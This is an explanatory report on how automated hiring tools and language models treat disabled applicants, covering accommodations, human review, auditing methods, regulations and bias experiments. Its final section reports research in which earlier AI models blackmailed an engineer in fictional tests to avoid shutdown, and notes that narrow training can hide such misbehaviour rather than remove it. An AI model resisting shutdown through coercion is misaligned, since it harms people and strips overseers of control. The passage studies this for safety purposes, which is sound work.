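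She asks to answer in writing. If she sends her request to the vendor, the insurer is still responsible for it, so the EEOC suggested that employers have vendors either forward requests immediately or agree by contract to provide accommodations themselves. The interview link may expire before the insurer replies. If the link works for five days and the insurer typically takes six to reply, most requests will fail even if the insurer eventually approves them all.

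Better speech recognition is another possible accommodation. Developers can adapt a program to one person by training it further on that person's recordings. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (2021), Green, MacDonald and colleagues tried this with 432 people who had many kinds of speech disorder and had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. They measured the word error rate:

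word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

The median word error rate was 31% for a program trained on typical speech and 4.6% for the adapted programs, which also did better than expert human transcribers. In a 200-word answer, that is about 62 errors versus 9. General programs have improved too. In the Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge, which gave researchers more than 400 hours of recordings from over 500 people with speech disabilities, the best entry had a word error rate of 8.1%.

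Adapted recognition might give the applicant a usable transcript, but the 2021 results are for short phrases, and long answers to unfamiliar questions may be harder to transcribe. Unless she already has an adapted program on her own device, she would also have to record 300 phrases, which is a lot to ask before a ten-minute interview. Even a perfect transcript would not change her score for speaking pace. Written answers, or a conversation with a manager who takes the time to understand her, would probably be cheaper and more reliable.

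The insurer must then give her written answers the same consideration as spoken ones. It should judge both by the same criteria and at the same stage, before it fills the vacancies. If managers worry that applicants will have an AI write their answers, a supervised sample of claims work would address that without requiring anyone to speak.

### Cases the software should not decide

Some applicants will never request an accommodation, so the insurer also needs to catch problems without a request. In selective prediction, a program decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough, and a person decides the rest. The insurer might measure confidence by a score's distance from the threshold and send everyone who scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to a manager.

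This can make the software's own decisions less fair. Suppose 1,000 applicants have typical speech and 20 have a speech impairment, and all 20 would do the job well. Bad transcripts give 12 of the 20 a score below 0.4.

| Applicants | Correct if the software decides every case | Cases it decides if it abstains between 0.4 and 0.6 | Correct decisions among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speech | 840 of 1,000 (84%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
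| Speech impairment | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15 | 3 (20%) |

Abstaining makes the software more accurate for people with typical speech and less accurate for people with speech impairments, widening the accuracy gap from 54 percentage points to 70. If the manager correctly judges the five people with speech impairments whose cases are referred, eight of the 20 will advance instead of six. But the 12 with the worst transcripts never reach the manager, because the software makes wrong decisions about them with high confidence.

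*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in real image and text data. Letting a model abstain more often could raise its average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and sometimes lowered its accuracy for the worst-off group. Such a drop is most likely when the model is wrong about a group more often than it is right, as in the insurer's case.

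Learning to defer is a more sophisticated approach, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They train the program to take into account how well the human decision maker handles different kinds of cases. In simplified form, the program passes on a case when

P(the person decides correctly | X) > P(the program decides correctly | X)

In their experiments, this improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the simulated human was biased. But to learn when a manager judges people with dysarthria better than the software does, the program needs past cases in which the insurer had both the manager's and the software's judgments and later learned the truth, and the insurer probably has hardly any.

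For rare disabilities, looking for signs that the measurement failed is safer. The insurer could send a case to a manager whenever the speech recognition program gave many words low confidence scores, a recording contained long silences, an answer was incomplete, or the applicant reported a problem. This rule would also catch people with bad microphones or strong accents, who deserve a second look too. Having the software detect assistive technology would be riskier because it could reveal a disability before a job offer.

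### Whether reviewers follow the score

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is willing to reject the software's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favored one race, participants also favored it, up to 90% of the time.

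Experienced staff with other evidence may be better at spotting a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A technical fault had made the county's software show some wrong risk scores, and staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could also see other information about each call, which may have helped them notice the errors.

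The insurer's manager should therefore watch the interview or read the applicant's written answers before seeing her score. A manager who sees only a bad transcript and a score of 0.35 has no independent basis for disagreeing. The Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" similarly. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for this applicant is the recording. The reviewer may not "default to the system output" and must have enough information to understand the tool's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its result.

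### Reassessment and rescoring

Suppose the applicant did not know about the speech analysis, took the interview and scored 0.35. The EEOC advised people in her position to contact the employer or vendor immediately, explain the problem, and ask for a different format or describe how they could do the job well despite the result. It also advised employers to train staff to process such requests quickly. She has 180 days to file a complaint with the agency, or 300 if a state or local employment discrimination law also covers the employer.

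The insurer can learn more by rescoring the interview she has already given. A person corrects the transcript, and the software scores it again. If her score rises to 0.62, the transcription errors kept her from meeting a manager. If it rises only to 0.45, the insurer can remove the scores for pace and eye contact and recalculate. If she is still below 0.5, her answers may have been weak, or the time limit may have cut them short.

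Researchers have automated a related kind of check. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, changes the features in a person's record that reveal a protected characteristic, giving them the values typical of a favored group, and has the program score the record again:

Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

The method compares an applicant's original score, s(x), with the score after the change, s(x′), and flags the decision if the two fall on different sides of the threshold. Suppose a résumé program gives someone with a ten-month employment gap a score of 0.44, and 0.57 once the auditor removes the gap. The difference, Δ = s(x) − s(x′), is −0.13. If the threshold lies between the two scores, the gap caused the rejection. The auditor needs only two scores per applicant and does not have to see the program's code.

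Barach tested the method on programs trained with public data about incomes and criminal defendants, examining race in both datasets and sex and age in the income data. In the income data, 0.9% of decisions were rejections that the change would have reversed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of these rejections, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership. But an auditor does not need this ranking, because calculating both scores already shows which decisions changed.

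The explanations can also be incomplete. One rejected person in the income data scored 28.1 before the change and 66.3 after it, a difference of 38.2 points. The explanation attributed 9.8 points to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of only 21.5. Barach calculates these contributions with a simplified version of the program. Someone contesting the decision could rely on the two scores but should treat the breakdown with caution.

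For disability, the method works when a recorded feature reflects the disability's effect, as an employment gap can. It cannot detect a barrier that no feature records, and Barach acknowledges that it covers only the proxies an auditor gives it. The game mismeasured the blind applicant's ability, and her record contains the resulting score of 0.2 but nothing about her screen reader. Even if the auditor added a field for blindness and changed it, her score would stay the same, because the program never used that field.

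For the applicant with dysarthria, an auditor could replace her speaking pace with a typical one, but her record doesn't include the words that the software failed to recognize. Someone has to go back to the recording or test her again.

### Records that need no disability census

An employer can keep a log of what people asked for, what happened and when, without recording any diagnoses. The insurer should be careful about sharing small totals, because colleagues may be able to guess who made the only request for written answers.

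| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation requests and response times | Which parts of the process cause trouble, and whether help arrives in time | How many people needed help but did not ask |
| Score changes on a retest in another format | Whether the original format lowered scores | The effect on people who did not retest |
| Reversals on appeal | Mistakes the insurer can study and correct | The error rate among all rejections |
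| People rejected before they could make a request | How many had no chance to ask | How many of them had a disability or could do the job |

A low number of accommodation requests can be a good sign or a very bad one. If 10,000 people apply and none requests an accommodation, they have probably not seen the request link or are afraid to use it. An auditor can test the request process by having volunteers submit requests.

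Retest scores need a comparison group. People usually ask for a retest after a bad result, and some of them were just unlucky, so their scores would tend to rise even in the same format. Suppose 30 people retake the interview in writing and gain 0.25 on average, while 30 others repeat it on video and gain 0.05. The written format then accounts for about 0.20 of the gain, provided the two groups are otherwise similar. They may not be, because people with a speech impairment are more likely to choose writing. But if that explains the large gain, the insurer has learned that its video interview may underrate these people. Even a single well-documented retest can justify changing the process for everyone.

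Early rejections are the easiest of these records to overlook. Suppose a chatbot asks about employment gaps before it shows the accommodation link, and rejects 3,000 of 10,000 applicants at that point. The request log would look the same whether 3 or 300 of those rejected had gaps because of illness. The insurer can count these rejections from its existing time stamps and can fix the problem by moving the link to the start.

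### Burden, disclosure, consistency and cost

A process that relies on requests puts much of the work on disabled applicants. They have to understand the tool, foresee the problem, ask for help and perhaps supply medical documents, while other applicants just take the interview. Asking also means disclosing something many people prefer to keep private. Legal guarantees of confidentiality don't remove either problem.

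The insurer can reduce both by letting every applicant choose between spoken and written answers without giving a reason. This is close to the anticipatory duty that British law places on service providers. The applicant with dysarthria could then choose writing, as could someone who stutters and has never told an employer about it. Someone who needs a sign language interpreter or an unusual device would still have to ask.

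Human judgment can be inconsistent, because one manager may accept written answers that another would reject. The insurer can limit this by giving managers the same criteria, requiring them to record reasons, and having two of them judge a sample of cases independently. Some inconsistency will remain, but the software's consistency is no advantage if it makes the same mistake about everyone with dysarthria.

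Review also costs money. If a manager spent 20 minutes on each of 10,000 applicants, the insurer would need about 3,300 hours for review. If it reviewed only the 300 who made a request, appealed, or had a failed recording, it would need 100 hours. A small employer that receives 50 applications may not need the software.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had published no estimate of what its rules would cost employers. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appeared, or else staggered deadlines. Asking for an estimate is reasonable, but the ADA already requires much of the work in the insurer's audit, or the insurer would have to do it anyway to defend its interview in court.

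### What California, Colorado and the EU require

California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment rules that took effect on October 1, 2025, and the state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 1, 2027. Colorado's law takes effect the same day. EU lawmakers have postponed most of the AI Act's duties for hiring software to December 2027.

| Duty | California employment rules | California privacy rules | Colorado | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
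|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | No | Yes, including how the tool works | Yes, but a general public notice is enough | Yes |
| Explanation after rejection | No | On request | Within 30 days | On request |
| Human review of a person's case | No | Opt-out or appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools | On request, where commercially reasonable | Trained staff must oversee the system, but no general right of appeal |

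California's employment rules contain no such procedures but are the most specific about disability discrimination. They warn that software analyzing tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate against disabled people, and that an employer may need to provide an accommodation. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years, and evidence about whether they tested for bias can help or hurt the employer's case in court. The applicant with dysarthria would have a strong argument under these rules, but she would first have to find out that the software had scored her voice.

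If the California privacy rules cover the insurer, they would help her find out. They apply to businesses with more than about $28 million in annual revenue and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover software only if it makes a decision without meaningful human involvement. They also let an employer refuse both an opt-out and an appeal if it uses the tool only to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant whose score is wrong might therefore have to show that the tool discriminates before she can appeal, although the appeal would have helped her show it.

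Colorado's final rules, adopted on November 19, 2026, start from nearly the opposite assumption about human involvement. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, reports that the rules presume a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time the reviewer had, and whether the reviewer could disagree. Companies of any size must comply. The law exempts some insurers' insurance decisions but not their hiring, so it would cover the claims clerk job.

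The explanation Colorado proposed requiring after a rejection could be very useful to the applicant. The Colorado Department of Law's August 2026 draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would have required employers to give the main, specific reasons for a rejection, disclose the person's score, and identify any inference behind it and the data used to make that inference. The applicant would learn that she scored 0.35 and that the software had drawn conclusions from her speech. An employer that could not explain how the tool had influenced its decision would have broken the rules. Seyfarth described the proposed human review as a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible.

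She could also ask the insurer to correct inaccurate personal data. The law does not require the insurer to correct scores or predictions, but she could argue that a transcript with the wrong words is inaccurate data about her. A corrected transcript would give her good grounds to ask a person to reconsider the decision.

Colorado's law is weaker in other ways. Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* notes that the state's earlier act, which never took effect, required users of AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, while the new one mainly requires notice and disclosure. Only the attorney general can enforce those duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for about two-fifths of one full-time job. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious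 and intentional violations".

It is also unclear when enforcement will begin. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the company xAI sued over the earlier act. None of this affects the applicant's right to sue for discrimination under existing law.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer people's emotions from their face or voice, including in video interviews, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers may still use AI to score the content of an answer. Once the Act's postponed duties apply, employers will have to tell applicants about the software, monitor it, and assign trained people with authority to oversee it. Vendors will have to design hiring tools so that those people can override the results, and make the tools accessible to disabled people. The GDPR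 permits some fully automated decisions with serious effects, and for most of these it already gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

An employer might escape many of Colorado's duties by using less AI. If the insurer's software only transcribed the interviews, and a manager read the transcripts without a score, the law would probably not apply, because it excludes tools that merely organize or present information for a person to review. But nearly a third of the applicant's words could be wrong in the transcript, and the manager might reject her for answers she never gave. The ADA would still apply, and the insurer could catch the errors by having the manager watch the video.

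## How language models judge disabled people and what training changes

A recruiter can give a language model a job description and two résumés and ask which candidate to interview. The answer depends on the model's training, which usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, also called alignment training, developers train it to follow instructions and behave as they intend. Several experiments have measured how language models treat disabled people, and one has compared models before and after post-training.

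### An experiment with 177 occupations

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and 9 without. They used US labor statistics to invent 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. The candidates differed in education, experience, grades and skills. A block of text near the top of each résumé stated the candidate's gender, whether they were Black or white, and whether they reported a disability. Each résumé came in eight versions, one for each combination of these traits.

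Each model chose between two different candidates 70,800 times. Because qualifications and demographics both varied, the researchers could estimate how much each mattered:

log(P(choose i) / P(choose j)) = β × (disability of i − disability of j) + similar terms for gender, race, each qualification and the order of the résumés

The coefficient β measures how much the disability label changes the log-odds that a model chooses a candidate, and a β of zero means the label has no effect. For post-trained models, β was −0.066. Between two otherwise identical candidates, these models chose the disabled one 6% less often than the other (odds of e^−0.066 = 0.94, or 48.3% against 51.7%). They chose women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones.

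An impact ratio of 0.94 would easily pass the four-fifths rule. Human employers have done much worse. In a review of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020, which Wang and colleagues use as their benchmark, disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses, and the gap in Ameri and colleagues' experiment with accounting jobs was 26%. The comparison is rough because the employers were deciding whether to reply to an application, while the models had to choose between two people and were told only that a candidate had an unspecified disability.

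The models also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Every model with post-training favored women, and all but two favored Black candidates, but some favored disabled candidates while others penalized them. The disability effect was largest in Olmo-3-7B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, though the overall contrast with race and gender remained when the researchers excluded that model. An employer normally uses one model and can't tell from the average over 20 whether that model penalizes disabled candidates.

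The penalty was larger for candidates with no work experience, whom the models chose about 11% less often if they reported a disability. The other résumés described general skills only in the work history, so these résumés didn't describe them at all. Without that information, the models seem to have made worse assumptions about disabled candidates. This could be a serious problem for people whom employers have kept out of work, although the experiment did not include anyone with an interrupted career. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people.

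### What post-training changed

To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten models with versions of the same architecture that had only been pre-trained. The table shows the weight on each characteristic, calculated from their published estimates.

| Characteristic | Before post-training | After post-training | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a disability | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
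| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |

The 152% increase means that disabled candidates in these pairs went from being 3% less likely to be chosen to 8% less likely, a large enough change to matter to a candidate.

But the last two rows show that the disability penalty shrank relative to qualifications. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random and barely responded to anything on a résumé. Afterward they responded much more strongly to all of it, but the weight on disability grew less than the weight on any qualification. A disability counted against a candidate as much as losing 0.37 years of work experience before post-training (0.035 / 0.094) and 0.22 years afterward (0.087 / 0.399).

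The contrast between groups is harder to dismiss. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weight on any qualification, while disabled candidates got no advantage. Post-training probably caused this contrast, because it is the main difference between the models in each pair. One pair is not an exact match, because the researchers compared Llama 3.3 with the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1. The comparison cannot show which part of post-training was responsible.

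Wang and colleagues looked for an answer in Olmo 3, the only model family in their sample with fully open training data. They used other language models to classify 110,295 conversations from the safety portion of its post-training data, and human checks agreed with the classifications at least 98% of the time. Disability came up in 4.6% of the conversations, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider in conversations about how people perceive or treat a group, where disability appeared 33% less often than race and 22% less often than gender. In conversations that advocated a group's equal standing, disability appeared 40% less often than race and 34% less often than gender.

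This is weak evidence about the cause, because the safety conversations are only about 5% of the 2.15 million examples in that dataset, and the researchers did not count mentions of disability in the rest. A shortage of examples could explain why disabled candidates gained less than women or Black candidates, but it doesn't obviously explain why they ended up worse off. Nobody has reported testing this directly by adding conversations until there were as many about disability as about race, repeating the post-training, and checking whether the penalty disappeared.

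The researchers also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer between its input and its answer. They gave a model the same two résumés twice, changing one candidate's demographic label the second time, and measured how far the change pushed the activations toward choosing that candidate. At the final layer of Olmo-3-32B, post-training shifted this effect by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was +0.049, the lowest of the three.

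Disability also had the lowest average shift in the two other models tested. But last-layer activations largely determine the answer, so a negative shift there is close to another measurement of the same behavior. It shows roughly where in the network the groups diverge, but not why.

The researchers suggest another explanation, which fits disability law well but which they did not test. The models may have mostly learned the usual norm for race and gender, that identity should not affect the decision, and this norm leaves out accommodation.

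### A résumé with extra honors

An earlier experiment, reported in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024), used more realistic signs of disability. The researchers took the real résumé of a computer science graduate student and made a second version that added a disability-related leadership award, scholarship, panel appearance and student organization membership. They asked GPT-4 which version better suited a research job at a large software company. The longer résumé was objectively stronger, and in separate tests GPT-4 did not penalize extra awards unrelated to disability.

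GPT-4 ranked the stronger résumé first in only 15 of 60 trials. In its explanations, it described the candidate's research as narrow, although the research was the same in both versions. It also faulted the candidate with autism-related honors for lacking leadership experience, even though that résumé had the additional leadership award.

The researchers then tried to fix the problem with a customized version of GPT-4. They gave it written instructions to review résumés "through the lens of disability justice" and to be aware that disabled people are underrepresented at work. The table shows how many times out of ten each version ranked the stronger résumé first.

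| Disability mentioned in the honors | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified disability | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 37 |

The total rose from 25% to 62%, but the result for depression did not change. With ten trials for each disability, the improvements were statistically significant only for deafness and unspecified disability. The experiment also used one résumé, one job and a model that is now several generations old.

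Instructions to avoid bias may not work in practice. In its research review, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple instructions of this kind failed in one set of hiring experiments once the prompts included realistic context. The bias in those experiments favored Black and female candidates, so the results are not evidence about disability, but they are a good reason to test any such fix in the setting where an employer will use it.

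### What models write about disabled people

In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied models' language instead of their choices. They had six models write 2,820 conversations in which two hiring managers discuss a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Most candidates were blind, were autistic or had cerebral palsy, and many profiles also gave a gender, nationality or caste. The researchers defined eight kinds of harm, such as treating everyone with a disability as alike, doubting a candidate's independence, or valuing someone mainly as a symbol of diversity. After testing a language model against expert labels, they used it to check each conversation for all eight.

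At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Some of the harmful remarks were compliments, such as Gemini 2.5's suggestion in one conversation that an autistic developer might be "someone who writes bug-free code". Four widely used filters for toxic language flagged nothing.

The 99.7% figure should be read with some care because the prompts made the candidate's identity prominent and a single remark was enough for a conversation to count. Several measures were so close to 100% for every disabled candidate that they barely showed which conversations were worse. The experiment also did not measure whether these remarks changed who got the job.

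Some of the language counted as harmful resembles what employers are expected to consider under disability law. In one of the researchers' example conversations, a manager wonders how a blind developer would use the company's tools and whether a screen reader would work with them. The researchers object that this makes the candidate's competence conditional on technology, when the managers should be discussing skills and experience. That is a fair criticism of two managers speculating in the candidate's absence, but an employer that wants its software to work with a screen reader has to raise the question at some point, preferably with the candidate.

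A model also needs accurate knowledge of accommodations, and Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) came closer to testing this in *AccessEval*. They wrote 234 ordinary questions on subjects such as education, finance and health care, and nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. For example, one question is how parents can support children's education at home, and one of its versions is about children with vision impairments. They put all 2,340 questions to 21 models and had another model grade the answers for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness.

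Depending on the model, 23% to 57% of the disability questions received answers that were graded noticeably lower than answers to the ordinary versions. The rate was highest for speech impairments, at 48% across the models. The models made some basic errors, such as recommending captions to people with visual impairments or a screen reader to people with hearing impairments. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone did not improve.

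Those percentages probably overstate the problem. Panda and colleagues counted a decline whenever the grade fell by at least 5% and did not subtract the cases where it rose, so grades that varied at random would still produce many declines. The questions that mention a disability may also be harder to answer well. However, a separate statistical test did find a real average decline for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about visual impairments, and the confusion between captions and screen readers is clearly a mistake.

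### What these experiments leave out

All four experiments compare the average result with and without a mention of disability, so they are group metrics applied to a language model instead of an employer. Matched résumés have an advantage over an employer's records, because the researchers know who is disabled and can repeat the test as often as they like. But the experiments still measure an average difference, which can be zero for a model that treats half of disabled candidates too harshly and the other half too generously.

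None of the experiments tests screen-out. In Wang and colleagues' data, the disability has no effect on the candidate's record, so a model that ignored the label would treat everyone correctly. In a screen-out case, the disability has already affected the evidence, so even a model with no prejudice could reject the blind applicant for a low game score or the applicant with dysarthria for a transcript full of errors.

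The experiments also cannot show whether a model would consider accommodations, such as a quiet room or an accessible test, because no résumé mentions any.

Glazko and colleagues mention a study of conventional hiring software that covered about 400,000 people. It compared candidates who used accommodations for colorblindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who did not, and found that the vendor's measures against bias were effective. Webster cautions in *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) that the researchers were affiliated with the platform they studied.

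A better test for language models would use cases with a known answer. Researchers could ask people with dysarthria to process sample claims, record who did the work well, and then give a model each person's faulty interview transcript. Some versions of the transcript would include a note that speech recognition had failed, or that the job can be done in writing. The researchers would score each person's result separately and count how often the model rejected someone who had shown they could do the work.

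### Three training targets and one résumé

Developers who want to improve a model's judgments have to decide what to train it toward. They could train it to ignore disability, to choose disabled and non-disabled candidates equally often, or to reason about what a person could do with accommodation.

Suppose an applicant for the insurer's claims job worked as a claims clerk for five years and then took two years off, which her résumé describes as medical leave. She has since completed a course in current claims software. She could do the job well if she could start late on days when she has hospital appointments, but her résumé doesn't mention that.

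A developer can train the model to ignore disability, so that it gives the same answer whether or not a résumé mentions one. The words "medical leave" then no longer affect the answer, but the résumé still shows the employment gap.

Wang and colleagues' estimates give a rough idea of the sizes involved. Suppose she is competing with someone identical except for two more years of experience and no mention of medical leave. Across the 20 models with post-training, a year of experience had a weight of 0.522, so the missing years cost her 1.045, and reporting a disability costs her another 0.066. Her chance of being chosen is

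1 / (1 + e^(1.045 + 0.066)) = 24.8%

If the model ignores the disability completely, her chance is

1 / (1 + e^1.045) = 26.0%

The training has raised her chance by about one percentage point. That figure assumes the model treats a gap only as missing experience, and a real model might penalize an interrupted career more heavily. The insurer may have a good reason to prefer experience, but if the preference screens her out because of a disability, it would have to show that a claims clerk needs seven years' experience rather than five.

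Keita and colleagues found a similar limit for gender. They gave five models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average. The versions differed in names, titles, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap. The wording accounted for the rest, so deleting the names would have left much of the gap in place.

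A developer could go further and train the model to ignore dates, but the model would then miss the evidence of her five years in the job. A model that ignores every mention of disability would also ignore a request for accommodation.

To **equalize average outcomes**, the developer rewards the model for choosing disabled and non-disabled candidates equally often. The easiest way for the model to do this may be to add a small bonus for anyone who reports a disability. If the bonus exactly cancels the average penalty of 0.066, her chance is again 26%.

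A larger bonus might not help her either. Suppose the model originally accepts 50 of 100 non-disabled candidates and 42 of 100 disabled candidates. Twenty of the disabled candidates have long medical gaps, and the model accepts 2 of them and 40 of the other 80. If training leads it to accept 48 of those 80, it accepts 50 candidates from each group. But it still accepts only 2 of the 20 with long gaps, and she may well be one of the 18 it rejects.

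The model also has to know who is disabled. If she had left out the word "medical", she would get no bonus.

Equal average scores across groups can be a sign that a model evaluates candidates poorly. Webster audited eight AI platforms for race and gender bias and found that several models that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience. Wang and colleagues' pre-trained models also showed small demographic effects, and they hardly responded to qualifications. Comparing averages is still useful for detecting problems, such as a model that penalizes every mention of disability, but it works much less well as a training target.

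The developer trains the model to consider whether she could do the essential functions with a reasonable accommodation, which means predicting Y(a) as well as Y(0). This approach comes closest to the legal question. A good answer would note that she did the same work for five years and has updated her skills. It would also note that time off for treatment is not evidence that she would do the job badly now, and would recommend an interview or a sample of claims work.

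But the model has no information about her appointments or whether the insurer allows late starts. It may infer that she had cancer, is probably still tired, and will need to work part-time. Although each inference might be statistically reasonable, her score could end up lower than if the model had ignored the leave. In one respect, this is worse than asking her the forbidden question about her diagnosis, because she would not know about the inferences and could not correct them. The errors in AccessEval also suggest that a model may recommend an accommodation that would be useless to her.

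The target therefore needs limits. A model could consider accommodations that a candidate has requested, or that follow from an obvious barrier in the test, without speculating about anyone's condition. It could also list the facts it lacks. The insurer could ask all its applicants whether they can do the listed duties with or without accommodation, which they can answer without disclosing a diagnosis. It could then have a person review the cases that the answers don't settle.

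Individualized judgment is the hardest target to train. A developer can calculate a selection rate automatically, but grading an answer about accommodation requires knowing what the disabled person could actually do. If another language model does the grading, it may share the misconceptions of the model being trained.

### What developers' documents ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has sections titled "Uphold fairness" and "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, equal and fair treatment of all individuals is among the values Claude should weigh, and Claude should not help businesses discriminate illegally against users.

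Such general principles are compatible with all three training targets. A model could apply a fairness principle by ignoring the applicant's medical leave, or by considering what she could do with a later start. These approaches might lead to different decisions about her, so a developer that wants the second would have to specify it.

A recent update to OpenAI's Model Spec could help with the tendency to guess. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. A hiring model that applied those ideas to a résumé might point out that it has no information about why someone took leave or what they need. This is an inference from the general wording, as the release notes do not mention hiring.

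### Whether training would carry over

Even with a good target, a model may learn to pass the test without learning the principle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, but its rate of bad behavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

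Training on examples that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered the rate to about 3%, and adding more of them lowered it to about 1%. But these examples closely resembled the test, and training on them did not reduce misbehavior in separate, broader audits. The researchers considered such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it.

Another dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, worked better. These conversations were quite different from the test, but training on them produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been essential. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behavior was 19%.

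None of these experiments concerned disability, so any lesson for hiring is an inference. A developer could train a model on thousands of Wang and colleagues' résumé pairs until reporting a disability had no effect. The model might still reject the applicant with the two-year gap, and the pairs would no longer be a useful warning sign. Training might carry over better to hiring if it used conversations in which an AI advises employers on accommodation requests and explains why a particular change would or would not help.

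There is also reason to expect less success here than Anthropic had. A model has probably already learned that blackmail is wrong, so training mainly has to make it act on that. Judging a disabled applicant also requires facts about the job, the barrier and the available accommodations, which good principles cannot supply.

A developer could test whether a model has learned more than its training examples by leaving some kinds of cases out of the training data. It might train the model on advice about deafness and speech impairments, then test it on applicants with medical gaps and on blind applicants with inaccessible test results. If the model improved only on deafness and speech impairments, it would have learned only the examples.
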